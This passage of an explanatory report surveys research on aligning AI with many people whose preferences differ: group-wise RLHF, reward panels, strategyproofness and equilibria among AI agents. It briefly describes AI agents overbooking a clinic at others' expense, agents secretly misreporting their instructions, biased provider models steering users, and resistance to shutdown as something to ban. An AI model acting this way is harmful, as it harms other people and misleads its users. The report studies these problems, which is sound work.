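The theorem applies to any finite number of groups, but the loss it guarantees shrinks as groups fill the space between the extremes. To calculate d for a group, one takes another group as a reference point and measures how much farther from it the first group lies than the next-farthest group does. With two groups, one that never picks response A and one that always does, d is 1 for both. Suppose instead there are eleven equal groups, which pick A 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the time. For the group at 0%, d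 falls to 0.1, because the group at 10% is nearly as far from the opposite end. For the nine groups in the middle, d is never positive, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any loss. The group at 0% is no better off than before, since the average is 50% in both cases, but the theorem guarantees a smaller loss for it.

All the experiments used two groups. In one experiment, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. Their choices were generated using a sentiment classifier and a length rule. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy text, while the new method produced text that was positive and short. In the other experiments, GPT-4 simulated annotators with opposing preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted both groups' choices about equally well. When one group was ten times larger, the model's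 accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42%, worse than chance, for the minority.

The method can also work out which group each annotator belongs to. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the models, and repeats. After four rounds, it had sorted all the simulated users correctly. But the researchers had built the data from two groups and set the method to find two, whereas nobody knows the right number for real annotators.

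### One policy for overlapping groups

Real groups overlap, so an assistant may have to give one reply to a user who is a pensioner, a nurse and a parent. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm for this situation, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). It handles one prompt at a time, with a fixed list of candidate responses. The developer names K groups in advance, and the assistant must be able to tell which of them a user belongs to, for instance from account settings or stored memory.

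The algorithm works with lotteries, which are fixed sets of probabilities for the candidate responses:

1. Every group gets a weight and a lottery of its own. At the start, all the lotteries match the output of a reference model.
2. When a user arrives, the algorithm looks up her groups and blends their lotteries, giving more influence to groups with higher weights.
3. It draws one response from the blend and another at random from the rest, and asks her which she prefers. She answers no other question.
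4. It moves the lotteries of her groups towards the winner and away from the loser, with a correction for how likely that pair was to come up. A group's weight rises if its lottery would have done better than the blend. Groups she does not belong to stay as they were.
5. The finished policy is the average of all the blending rules from training. A new user gets the average for her own combination of groups.

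GLHF learns one lottery for each group and works out the blend for a combination of groups only when it needs one, so it can serve a user whose combination never appeared in training. With 20 yes/no attributes, it learns 40 lotteries, two for each attribute. Learning a separate lottery for each combination would require 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 lotteries.

The guarantee compares the policy with the best single lottery for each group. Suppose a rival lottery replaced the policy for everyone in group k. The error for that group is the largest margin by which any allowed rival would win, so an error of 0.1 means that the rival wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%. With high probability, the error for every group is at most

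8√x + 8x, where x = (m − 1) × H / (T × pₖ)

Here m is the number of responses, T is the number of comparisons and pₖ is the group's share of the population. H contains the logarithm of K and terms for the desired confidence and for how far the policy may drift from the reference model. As the error goes to zero, the distortion guaranteed for each group approaches the best that any method can guarantee for a whole population.

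### What a thousand groups cost

In the formula, the required data depends much more on the size of the groups than on their number. Going from 10 to 1,000 equal, separate groups shrinks each group's share from 10% to 0.1%, which alone multiplies the required data by 100. The logarithm of K triples, so H grows by a factor between 1 and 3. The total increase is therefore between 100-fold and 300-fold.

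The table gives the results for four responses, an error of 0.1, 95% confidence and the drift limit that Brodkey and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Groups | Share of each | Comparisons that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 separate groups | 10% | 2.1 million |
| 1,000 separate groups | 0.1% | 400 million |
| 1,000 overlapping groups | 10% | 4 million |
| 40 groups from 20 evenly split attributes | 50% | 0.5 million |
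| 1,048,576 separate combinations | 0.0001% | 710 billion |

Increasing the number of groups a hundredfold requires less than twice as much data if each group still contains a tenth of the population. If the groups do not overlap, the same increase requires 187 times as much data. The case in the last row would require about 90 comparisons from every person on Earth, all on the same prompt.

These figures come from a worst-case guarantee, so a developer will often need far fewer comparisons. They also apply to a single prompt, and an assistant receives millions of different ones. To use the method in practice, the developer would have to apply what it learned from one prompt to others, which the theorem does not cover.

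GLHF needs less data because its guarantee doesn't cover combinations of the named groups. Suppose half of all users are young and half old, and half of each live in cities and half in the country. Young people in cities and old people in the country want response A, while everyone else wants B. Each of the four named groups is then evenly split, so no single lottery can satisfy more than half of any of them. A policy that always gives A meets the guarantee for all four groups, even though half the population never gets the response it wants. The developer could add "old people in cities" as a fifth group, but would first have to think of it, and would then need more data because the group is a smaller share of users.

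Well-chosen groups, however, can remove much of the loss that comparisons cause. Brodkey and colleagues prove that distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite response, provided the drift limit lets the assistant give it. In the lopsided population, an assistant that could tell the two groups apart would give A to the 60% and B to the 40%. Average welfare would be 0.76, compared with 0.70 from the best single response. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, dividing people into groups does not help in the worst case, however many groups there are.

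### Coffee and the colour of the sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people rated four coffees. They used about a tenth of the data to help choose six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They turned the ratings of the remaining 3,369 people into one comparison per person, in which the higher-rated coffee won. They trained on nine tenths of these people at a time and used the ratings of the other tenth to measure welfare.

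| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with several groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The second row matters most because it gives the results for the same algorithm without the groups. Nearly all the improvement over Nash learning comes from knowing which groups a person belongs to. But serving the four coffees at random did almost as well as GLHF. The methods that learned one lottery for everybody raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than random service would have.

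In the other experiment, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to why the sky is blue while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. The gain was larger here, but ratings from a model following persona descriptions may split into clearer groups than real people's would. Random choice did badly partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong.

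The coffee result is encouraging because the tastes are real and about 3,000 comparisons were enough, although the formula calls for hundreds of thousands. But six groups are too few to confirm how the number of comparisons needed grows with K. The comparisons also followed the ratings perfectly, but when the researchers added a lot of noise, a version of GLHF that used random pairs did slightly worse than serving the coffees at random.

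### How many kinds of people there are

If a few groups capture most of the differences between people, there is less need for methods that handle thousands. The best evidence that they do comes from *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025). In that study, one language model read some of a person's past ratings and wrote a short description of that person's values, such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model used this value profile to predict the person's other ratings.

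To form clusters, the researchers took 100 such profiles and searched for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was assigned the closest match. They then tested the clusters on new people by measuring how much a cluster improved predictions compared with knowing nothing about the person. They call this kind of improvement usable rater information, and they expressed it as a percentage of the improvement from seeing all of the person's example ratings.

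Grouping people into just two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in DICES, where 160 people judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic, and 51% in OpinionQA, which covers about 10,000 respondents to an American opinion survey. With eight clusters, the predictions were roughly as good as with a separate profile for every person.

Clusters also kept at least 20% of the information in two other large datasets, but they were less predictive there. One contains hate speech judgements from 864 people. The other, ValuePrism, contains moral judgements whose "raters" are about 4,500 values, rights and duties instead of people. Eight clusters were unlikely to summarise thousands of deliberately different values, so the ValuePrism result is weak evidence about how many kinds of people exist. The hate speech result is the more serious exception, though Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge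 that they can't fully tell whether the people in that dataset are harder to group or the search missed the right clusters.

Even when eight clusters match the individual profiles, they lose information, because the profiles themselves keep only a little over 70% of the information in the original ratings. Usable information also includes only the differences between people that this particular model could predict. PRISM had too few chatbot preferences for firm conclusions. The evidence for a small number of groups is therefore strongest for toxicity and politics, and weakest for what people want from an assistant.

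The clusters also differ between topics. In OpinionQA they largely separate liberals from conservatives. In DICES they separate people by how sensitive they are to toxic language, and with four clusters they cut across age, gender and other demographic groups almost evenly. Knowing a person's cluster in one dataset may therefore be little help in predicting their cluster in the other. If each of 20 topics splits people into two unrelated clusters, there are again about a million possible combinations. A modeller who studies one topic at a time can manage with few groups, but a model of everything an assistant does may need to let groups overlap, as GLHF does.

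The modeller's choice of groups also matters. In DICES, two value clusters predicted people's ratings better than their country did. A developer who gave GLHF only the usual demographic groups would meet every guarantee and still miss the main disagreement about toxic language.

### A small panel of reward functions

A developer may not need to sort people into groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a panel of several weighted reward functions. The panel is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the reward functions that score A higher hold a share of the total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer A. If 30% of annotators prefer A, for example, those reward functions should hold 30% of the weight. The developer trains one assistant for each reward function, then picks among them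 at random, lets users choose, or shows several answers side by side.

The required size of the panel depends on the accuracy wanted, not on the number of people or groups. If ε is the average squared difference between the panel's shares and the true ones, a panel with on the order of 1/ε reward functions is enough. Opinion polls work in a similar way. With k randomly chosen people, the squared error in an estimated share is on average at most 1/(4k). For 25 people that is 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points, whether they come from a village or from the whole world. Reducing the error to 1 point would take up to 2,500 people.

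This proves that a small panel exists, but a developer can't build it by copying 25 people, because nobody observes a person's complete reward function. Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated panel is computationally hard, even with a single prompt and exact knowledge of every percentage. No efficient algorithm exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. An imperfect panel is easier to find. The researchers added reward functions one at a time, training each on the remaining error, and the resulting panels matched the annotators' percentages more closely than any single reward function could.

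A panel with a small average error can still leave out a minority completely. Dropping a group that makes up 1% of the population changes each percentage by at most 1 point and barely changes the squared error. A random draw of 25 people includes no one from such a group 78% of the time. Halpern and colleagues prove a related result, that a developer can remove reward functions representing extreme views with a modest loss of calibration. They present this as a safeguard against undesirable views, but a small group with unusual and legitimate needs could be removed in the same way.

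A panel also doesn't show which opinions go together. Suppose half of all people want blunt answers and half want gentle ones, while half want long answers and half want short ones. One panel might contain a blunt-and-long and a gentle-and-short reward function, and another might contain a blunt-and-short and a gentle-and-long one. Both match the percentages, and without annotator codes the data may not show which is closer to the truth. A panel can reproduce the spread of opinion on each question, but predicting which people will form an alliance requires knowing how their opinions combine.

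### When everybody has to agree

Nayebi (2026) makes the strongest claim that large numbers cause trouble, in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*. In this model, N agents, both people and AI systems, have to agree on M tasks. For each task, a function gives every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information about which state they are in. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, with high probability, the values any two of them expect differ by at most ε on every task.

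Nayebi's most general result is a lower bound. For some tasks and starting beliefs, the agents must exchange on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the cost. Going from 10 agents to 1,000 multiplies it by 10,000.

Nayebi (2025) gives a longer version of the proof in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*. The proof uses a simple example in which each agent holds a private number and the agents have to agree on the sum. Two agents who know nothing of each other's numbers need about log(1/ε) bits to agree to within ε. The bound counts these bits for every pair of agents on every task. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,000 agents form 499,500, which is why N² appears in the bound.

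But in this example the agents don't need a separate exchange for every pair. One agent could collect the numbers, add them up and send everybody the total. With 1,000 agents that takes 1,998 messages, and if the total is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, seven bits per message give a precision of 0.01. Nayebi states the bound for all protocols, but the sum example appears to support growth in proportion to N, not N². The dependence on M is more convincing, because separate tasks can have unrelated answers. Nayebi's main advice, that people should agree on a short list of values for AI systems instead of trying to encode all of them, also concerns M.

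Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible, using a protocol that needs at most on the order of

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages, where D is the number of possible states and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Going from 10 to 1,000 agents multiplies the second term by 100 trillion. That is a ceiling for one protocol in the worst case, though, and a better protocol might need far fewer messages. For agents with limited computing power, the ceiling is already beyond the number of atoms in the universe with two agents and one task. In that case the cost comes from imitating perfectly rational agents, so reducing the number of participants would not help.

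A more basic problem is that alignment may not require this kind of agreement. Nayebi's agents all use the same function for a task and differ only in their beliefs about the world, but people can share every belief and still want different things. The six users who like direct answers may know exactly how frightening the other four find them, and further messages would not make the two sides value the direct reply equally. GLHF doesn't require its groups to agree on anything, and the assistant doesn't need these users to agree either. To find the reply with the highest average welfare, the assistant needs one honest report from each person, so the number of reports grows in proportion to N.

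Nayebi accepts that agents may sometimes need to agree only on the best action, not on exact values. For example, two doctors can both prescribe a drug even if one puts its success rate at 60% and the other at 80%. A vote requires even less agreement, since voters accept a result that some of them opposed. Requiring full agreement is reasonable for a small set of rules that everyone must live under and nobody may override, such as a ban on AI systems resisting shutdown, but it is too strict for deciding how blunt an assistant should be.

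### Where the number of groups matters

One way to test whether a property depends on the number of groups is to split one group into two identical halves, which changes nobody's preferences. Average welfare and the policy that maximises it stay the same. A method that weights each group equally, like the server that averaged one reward per country, may produce a different result because the divided group now counts twice. The worst-off group's score stays the same if the halves are identical, but it can fall if a finer division separates out people who were doing badly in a group that seemed well off.

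Splitting a group in half at least doubles the data needed to protect it, because each half has only half the original share. The data needed for protection therefore depends much more on the size of the smallest group a developer wants to protect than on the total number of groups. The number of groups hardly matters for reproducing the spread of opinion, as long as the developer can tolerate errors about small minorities.

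The number of groups matters most when they act for themselves by bargaining, vetoing or misreporting what they want. Adding participants can then make the problem harder or easier. Guaranteeing that nobody gains by lying can reduce welfare by a factor as large as the number of participants, but a population in which no single member has much influence can be easier to model than a committee of twelve.

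## Equilibria among many people and many AI systems

Miller asked whether many people and AI systems with conflicting goals can reach a Pareto-efficient equilibrium. The answer depends on how they interact, so no general guarantee or impossibility proof is available.

Efficient outcomes exist under mild conditions, however many people there are. Give each person a positive weight and choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of utilities:

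w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with every weight above zero

If some other outcome made one person better off and nobody worse off, its weighted sum of utilities would be higher, which contradicts the choice of the outcome with the highest sum. The argument only requires that a highest sum exists, which is certain when the number of options is finite. Any positive weights work, so nobody has to compare utilities between people.

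Efficiency rules out almost no outcomes when people want opposite things. If two people share a household robot for ten hours a day and each wants all of its time, giving one person an extra hour always takes an hour from the other. Every division of the ten hours is therefore efficient, including one that gives them all to one person.

Equilibria also exist in most models. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one, if players may choose at random. There are exceptions when participants design rules for others. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026) revisits a 1982 example by the economist Roger Myerson. Two principals (people or firms on whose behalf an agent acts) each design a scheme to make their own agent report private information truthfully. A tiny change in one scheme can give the other principal's agent a reason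 to lie, and no pair of schemes is stable. Roberson proves that an equilibrium exists if the principals tolerate some expected gain from lying, however small. The paper is about firms and teams, but companies that deploy AI agents with private information could face the same problem.

The hard questions are whether self-interested choices lead to an efficient outcome, and to which one.

### Two agents and a clinic

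Suppose Ana and Ben each have an AI agent that books appointments at the same clinic. Each agent can book one slot, or book several and cancel the spares at the last minute. The table gives Ana's utility first and Ben's second.

| | Ben's agent books one | Ben's agent books several |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent books one | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| Ana's agent books several | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Whatever Ben's agent does, Ana gets 2 more points if her agent books several slots, and the same is true for Ben. The only equilibrium gives them 3 points each, although both would prefer the outcome that gives them 6 each. The equilibrium is also the only one of the four outcomes that isn't efficient.

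Both agents in this example are perfectly aligned with their owners, and that alignment produces the bad result. One of Miller's commenters wanted researchers to first solve the problem of aligning AI with one person, but even a complete solution to that problem would not address this one.

Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation. Suppose each agent books one slot until the other books several, and from then on always books several. An agent that books several first gains 2 points in that round but loses 3 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always at least 40%, following this strategy is an equilibrium, and the outcome is efficient. But booking several slots every time is still an equilibrium too, so repetition doesn't guarantee the good outcome. The threat of retaliation also depends on the agents recognising each other, which is harder in a city with a million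 anonymous agents.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a more cautious goal in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). They consider people who have representatives, such as AI agents, play a game for them, and who can change the representatives' instructions beforehand. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every person at least as well off as the original instructions would have, however the representatives would have played under them.

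Two AI agents might negotiate over a disputed refund for their owners. If both insist, they end up in a lawsuit and each owner loses 5 points. If one insists and the other yields, their owners get 2 and 0 points respectively. If both yield, each owner gets 1 point. This game has several equilibria, and the owners may not know which one their agents will play.

Replacing the lawsuit with arbitration, in which each owner loses only 1 point, can make both owners worse off, because the agents will insist more often when a clash does less harm. In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each agent's chance of insisting rises from 1/6 to 1/2, and each owner's expected result falls from 0.83 to 0.50.

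Under the safe version, both agents have instructions to negotiate as though each owner would still lose 5 points in a clash, and to go to arbitration if one happens. The agents then play exactly as before, so they still clash in 1 case out of 36, but each owner loses 1 point instead of 5, which raises the expected result to 0.94. The change would not hurt anyone even if the agents were playing some other equilibrium.

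This approach suits a society with differing values because the designer only has to know that everybody prefers arbitration to a lawsuit. However, each owner must be able to verify the other agent's instructions, since an agent that secretly treats clashes as minor could insist more often. The agents must also treat the new game like the old one. The improvement doesn't settle who gets the 2 points or guarantee efficiency, since both owners would still rather have yielded than gone to arbitration.

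### One robot and many people

People who share a single AI system can also be in conflict. In an assistance game, a robot serves a person and learns what the person wants from their actions. The person has no reason to mislead the robot, because both want the same result. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends this model to a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's utilities, which gives each person a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

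Suppose a robot watches Ana and Ben do housework and then divides its own time as they did on average. Ana wants the robot to spend half its time in the garden, while Ben never gardens. If Ana gardens half the time, the robot will garden only a quarter of the time, but she can get the half she wants by gardening all the time. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the most useful misleading demonstration even for long sequences of actions, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect the robot from being misled.

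How much a person gains by misleading the robot depends on what the other people involved want. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) placed simulated people in a small grid world. One person did best by being honest when the other person's goals overlapped with theirs, but gained by misleading the robot when the other person wanted something entirely different. A modeller therefore needs to know how preferences are distributed even to predict how much people will lie.

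A 1978 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard limits what better rules could achieve. If a procedure gives everyone a best way to act whatever the others do, it must be a lottery over procedures in which either only two outcomes are possible, as in a majority vote between two replies, or one person alone decides. A robot with hundreds of possible actions, whose choice depends on everybody's input at once, will usually be open to manipulation.

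Fickinger and colleagues avoid this obstacle by making demonstrations matter to the people who give them. A person's total utility becomes

β × (utility from their own demonstration) + (utility from what the robot then does)

where β measures how much the demonstration itself matters. Clicking on a website has a β close to zero. Someone who cooks dinner while the robot watches also has to eat the dinner, so pretending to love fish is costly.

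In one of their examples, three people vote on three options, and a random draw settles ties. Each person's utilities add up to 1. One person values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for the second and third options. If the first person votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie worth 0.33 to them on average, while voting for the second option secures 0.4. If the vote is also a demonstration with a β of 1, lying loses 0.1 and gains only about 0.07, so honesty is better. The share of possible utilities for which lying can benefit the voter falls from 1/3 when β is 0 to 1/9 when β is 1. This calculation counts every set of utilities equally, so the shares in a real population could be quite different.

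Complete honesty requires a larger β. If all utilities are whole numbers between 0 and M, nobody gains by lying once β exceeds M. If utilities can take any value, β must exceed M divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best option and their next best. A large population will include some people who are nearly indifferent between their top two options, and they give up almost nothing by lying. In practice, costly demonstrations therefore reduce lying but don't eliminate it.

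Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from messages on Twitter in 2016, and within 24 hours a group of pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such messages have consequences for the sender. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

Even honest demonstrations can leave out information the robot needs. Suppose Ana values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that people take turns operating the robot, which carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Each person then chooses options from best to worst, revealing a full ranking. The guaranteed bound on this method's distortion grows roughly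 with the square root of the number of options and doesn't depend on the number of people.

### What honest labels cost

An annotator who compares chatbot responses has almost no stake in the comparison itself, so RLHF is close to the case where β is zero. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when annotators choose their labels to steer the final assistant. As in the model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features.

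One of their examples shows how a single person can benefit from labeling dishonestly. Its two features can be read as brevity and warmth. Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, and response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both people label honestly, A wins with a total utility of 1 to B's 0.75. If Ana labels responses as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's apparent total drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins. Ana's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

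Unlike the ten users of the shared assistant, Ana gains even if only she lies, because she can invent a dislike. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, is not strategyproof either. They also show that under another published method, which maximises average welfare, one dishonest annotator can in the worst case reduce average welfare almost to zero, even though an excellent policy is available.

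Requiring a method to be strategyproof, so that annotators have no reason to lie, can also reduce welfare. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators can achieve only 1/k of the best policy's average welfare, which is a distortion of k. The proof uses a result closely related to Gibbard's theorem, under which such a method must either follow one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options. Suppose the method always follows Ana, one of ten annotators. She values response A at 1 and response B at 0.99, while the other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The method chooses A, for an average welfare of 0.1, although B would give 0.999. More data doesn't help, because the loss occurs even with complete information about what everyone wants, and using that information would give someone a reason to lie.

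This is again a worst case over all possible preferences, and the paper doesn't estimate how large the loss is in any real population. To get around the result, Kleine Buening and colleagues use medians. If five people weight brevity at −2, 0, 1, 3 and 4, the median is 1. If the person at 4 claims to want 100, the median stays at 1, while the average rises from 1.2 to 20.4. Their method estimates each annotator's weights, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under cautious estimates of those medians. The gain from lying then shrinks as each annotator labels more comparisons.

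The method needs two extra assumptions. First, the assistant must be able to adjust every feature independently, so that, for example, making a response as brief as possible doesn't limit how warm it can be. Second, the median must be close to the average. The second assumption fails for the lopsided population, whose median member prefers the worse response. The method can also need a lot of data. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed loss from estimation errors is k × √(d/n), where k is the number of annotators, d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator. With 100 annotators and ten features, each annotator must make ten million comparisons to bring the guaranteed loss down to 0.1. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't establish this.

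### Companies with different biases

So far, a single system or developer has tried to serve everyone. But in a market with several AI companies, users can leave. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether competition can give a user the benefits of an aligned model when every available model is misaligned.

In their model, a user has to choose an action without knowing some relevant fact about the world. Several providers have information about that fact, and each wants to influence the action. The main assumption is that the user's utility u lies close to a weighted average of the providers' utilities:

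| w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + w_kU_k + c − u | ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest error. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull.

For example, a doctor can consult two medical models, each sponsored by the maker of one drug. For one patient, the doctor values drug A at 0.6 and drug B at 0.4. The first model's sponsor values them at 0.8 and 0.2, and the second's at 0.4 and 0.6. Both sponsors are biased, and the second ranks the drugs in the wrong order. But the sponsors' values average to 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the doctor's, so ε is 0.

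The clearest theorem is about a user who tests all the models and then uses only the best one. In every equilibrium, this user's utility is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would provide. If it were lower, any provider could switch to behaving like the aligned model, and the user would choose that provider. The user's utility would then rise by more than 2ε, so the weighted average of the providers' utilities would rise too. At least one provider would therefore gain by switching, which cannot happen in an equilibrium.

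Collina and colleagues prove similar results for users who consult every model, but these need further assumptions, such as that the user could learn from an aligned model which action is best. All the results also assume that the providers reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games, and that users draw the right conclusions from the models' outputs.

Competition only removes biases that differ between providers. If both drug makers would rather sell a drug than have the doctor prescribe rest, every weighted average of their preferences also favors selling a drug. Judging by the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, shared biases seem common. The model of competition also assumes that a provider cares what the user does, regardless of who gave the advice, which doesn't describe a company that mainly wants subscriptions or attention.

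The researchers tested the main assumption by checking whether a weighted combination of models matches a person better than the best single model does. For 1,000 moral scenarios, the best combination of 100 differently prompted models reduced the squared error by about 52%. The "person" in this test was also a language model, prompted to judge like someone with common sense. For films, the target was the average rating from real viewers, and the error fell by 71% to 75%. Combinations also better matched individual respondents in an American opinion survey. A plain average of the models worked poorly for films, so the weights matter.

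They also computed equilibria for small markets with up to six providers, three to five states of the world and three to nine actions. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound, and moving from one provider to two usually brought a large gain. But all of these utilities were invented except one set based on film ratings.

### One model for everybody, or one for each

The first paper models one user, or many users who all want the same thing. A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), adds users with different utilities. It compares providers that can treat each user differently with providers that must offer everyone the same model.

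The earlier result also holds with personalised models under two conditions, which the paper calls weak market alignment. Each provider's utility must split into separate parts, one for each user's action, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern that user. Then, in every equilibrium, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned provider that has the information all the providers share. The proof applies the earlier argument to each user separately.

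With a shared model, the same conditions are not enough. In the paper's counterexample, two users can each guess a number that both providers know, or opt out. If, for example, there are 200 possible numbers and a correct guess is worth 1, a blind guess is worth only 0.005 on average, less than the 0.01 a user gets for opting out. The first provider gains 1/3 if user 1 guesses correctly and 2/3 if user 2 opts out. The second provider gains the same amounts with the users swapped. Anything a provider reveals reaches both users, so each provider prefers to reveal nothing. Both users opt out and get 0.01 each, although either provider could have gotten them 1 each by revealing the number.

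This equilibrium is inefficient if only the users' interests count. It is Pareto-efficient if the providers' interests count too, because each provider gets 2/3 and would get only 1/3 if the users learned the number. The answer to Miller's question therefore depends on whether one counts the companies that own the AI systems as part of the society.

Personalisation reverses the result. The first provider tells user 1 the number, the second tells user 2, and both users get a payoff of 1. The providers are now in a prisoner's dilemma themselves, since both would have earned more by staying silent, but this time the dilemma benefits the users.

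A shared model can still work under stronger conditions. If each provider's utility is a weighted combination of the users' utilities, and providers can reveal everything they know, every user again does nearly as well as they would with an aligned provider. But if a provider benefits when a new user opts out, that user's arrival can give the provider a reason to stop informing the existing users. With personalised models, the existing users keep their guarantee when someone new arrives.

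Collina and colleagues tested these conditions with American survey data from 2017 and 2021, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weighted combinations of models matched the groups better as more models became available, although very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest ideological group to match. Errors were about 30% to 40% larger under the stronger condition. The guarantee for a shared model multiplies this error by a factor that grows when no provider gives some group much weight. With a single provider, the factor for the worst-covered group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000. Utilities run only from 0 to 1, so a factor in the thousands makes the guarantee worthless unless the error is extremely small.

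The table shows where the preferences in these tests came from.

| Test | Users' preferences | Providers' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | Prompted language model | 100 prompted versions of the same model |
| Films | Average ratings from real viewers | 100 prompted versions of a model |
| Survey, individuals | Real respondents' answers | Answers of nine language models |
| Survey, groups | Share of each group choosing each answer | Answers of language models |
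| Small markets | Mostly invented | Mostly invented |

Even the estimated preferences rest on strong assumptions. In the test with demographic groups, if 60% of a group chose an answer, that answer has a utility of 0.6 for the group, which again treats popularity as strength of preference. The language models' answers serve as a proxy for what companies want, although the data include no competition between companies.

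More importantly, the users in both papers have no conflicts with one another, because each user's utility depends only on that user's own action. Ana doesn't care what Ben does. Perfectly personalised agents would still overbook the clinic. This kind of competition can correct a conflict between users and companies, but it doesn't address the conflicts among users that Miller was mainly asking about.

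### Replacing a million opponents with a distribution

When a million people affect one another, tracking every pair is impractical, but large numbers can make a game simpler. A mean-field game replaces a player's many opponents with a description of the population's overall behavior.

Suppose a million home assistants each decide whether to charge a car early or late at night, and let x be the share that charges early. Charging early is worth 8 − 10x and charging late is worth 5 − 10(1 − x), because the grid gets crowded. Both an assistant's best choice and the efficiency of the outcome depend only on x, so there is no need to track what each of the other 999,999 does. In equilibrium, x is 65%, and both times are worth 1.5. This is inefficient, since a lottery that assigned 57.5% of the cars to the early period would raise everyone's expected value to 1.61.

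In more general models, people move between states, such as a full or an empty battery. In a mean-field equilibrium, each person's policy is a best response to the population's distribution over these states, and the distribution stays the same when everyone follows that policy. *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games Under Model Mismatches* (Wang, 2026) proves that such equilibria exist even when players guard against errors in their model of the world. It also shows that the equilibrium policy is nearly optimal in a game with a large but finite number of players, though this result requires extra stability assumptions when model errors are possible.

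*Principal-agent problem with multiple principals* (Hu, Ren and Yang, 2019) models one agent who works for one of n employers at a time and can switch between them, while the employers compete by offering contracts. Each employer would prefer one contract while the agent works there and a different one while the agent works elsewhere, but the contract can't depend on where the agent is. A plan that is optimal at the start may therefore stop being optimal after a switch, so the usual step-by-step method of solving such problems fails. With infinitely many employers, an agent who leaves has no chance of returning, so each employer only has to plan for the time when the agent works there, which makes the problem solvable.

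This simplification relies on the people being similar. In Wang's description, agents in the limit become "infinitesimal, anonymous, and indistinguishable". Infinitesimal means nobody can change the overall distribution alone. Anonymous means only the number of people who do something matters, not who they are. Indistinguishable means people have the same options and utility function, and differ only in their current state.

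The last assumption is the easiest to relax. A modeller can divide the car owners into types, such as night-shift workers and commuters, and give each type its own utilities and its own share of early chargers. But the modeller must then know how common each type is, which again requires a preference distribution.

The other two assumptions are harder to give up. An AI system that manages charging for half a city is too large to treat as infinitesimal, and so is a group of users who agree to exaggerate together, as three of the ten people with the shared assistant did. A mean-field model suits traffic, electricity use and other settings where people act separately, but not the bargaining among factions that Miller described.

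### Sixty-nine people and their agents

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from proofs and simulations, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let AI agents trade on behalf of real people. Each of 69 Anthropic employees received a $100 budget, and versions of the company's model Claude bought and sold the employees' belongings for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

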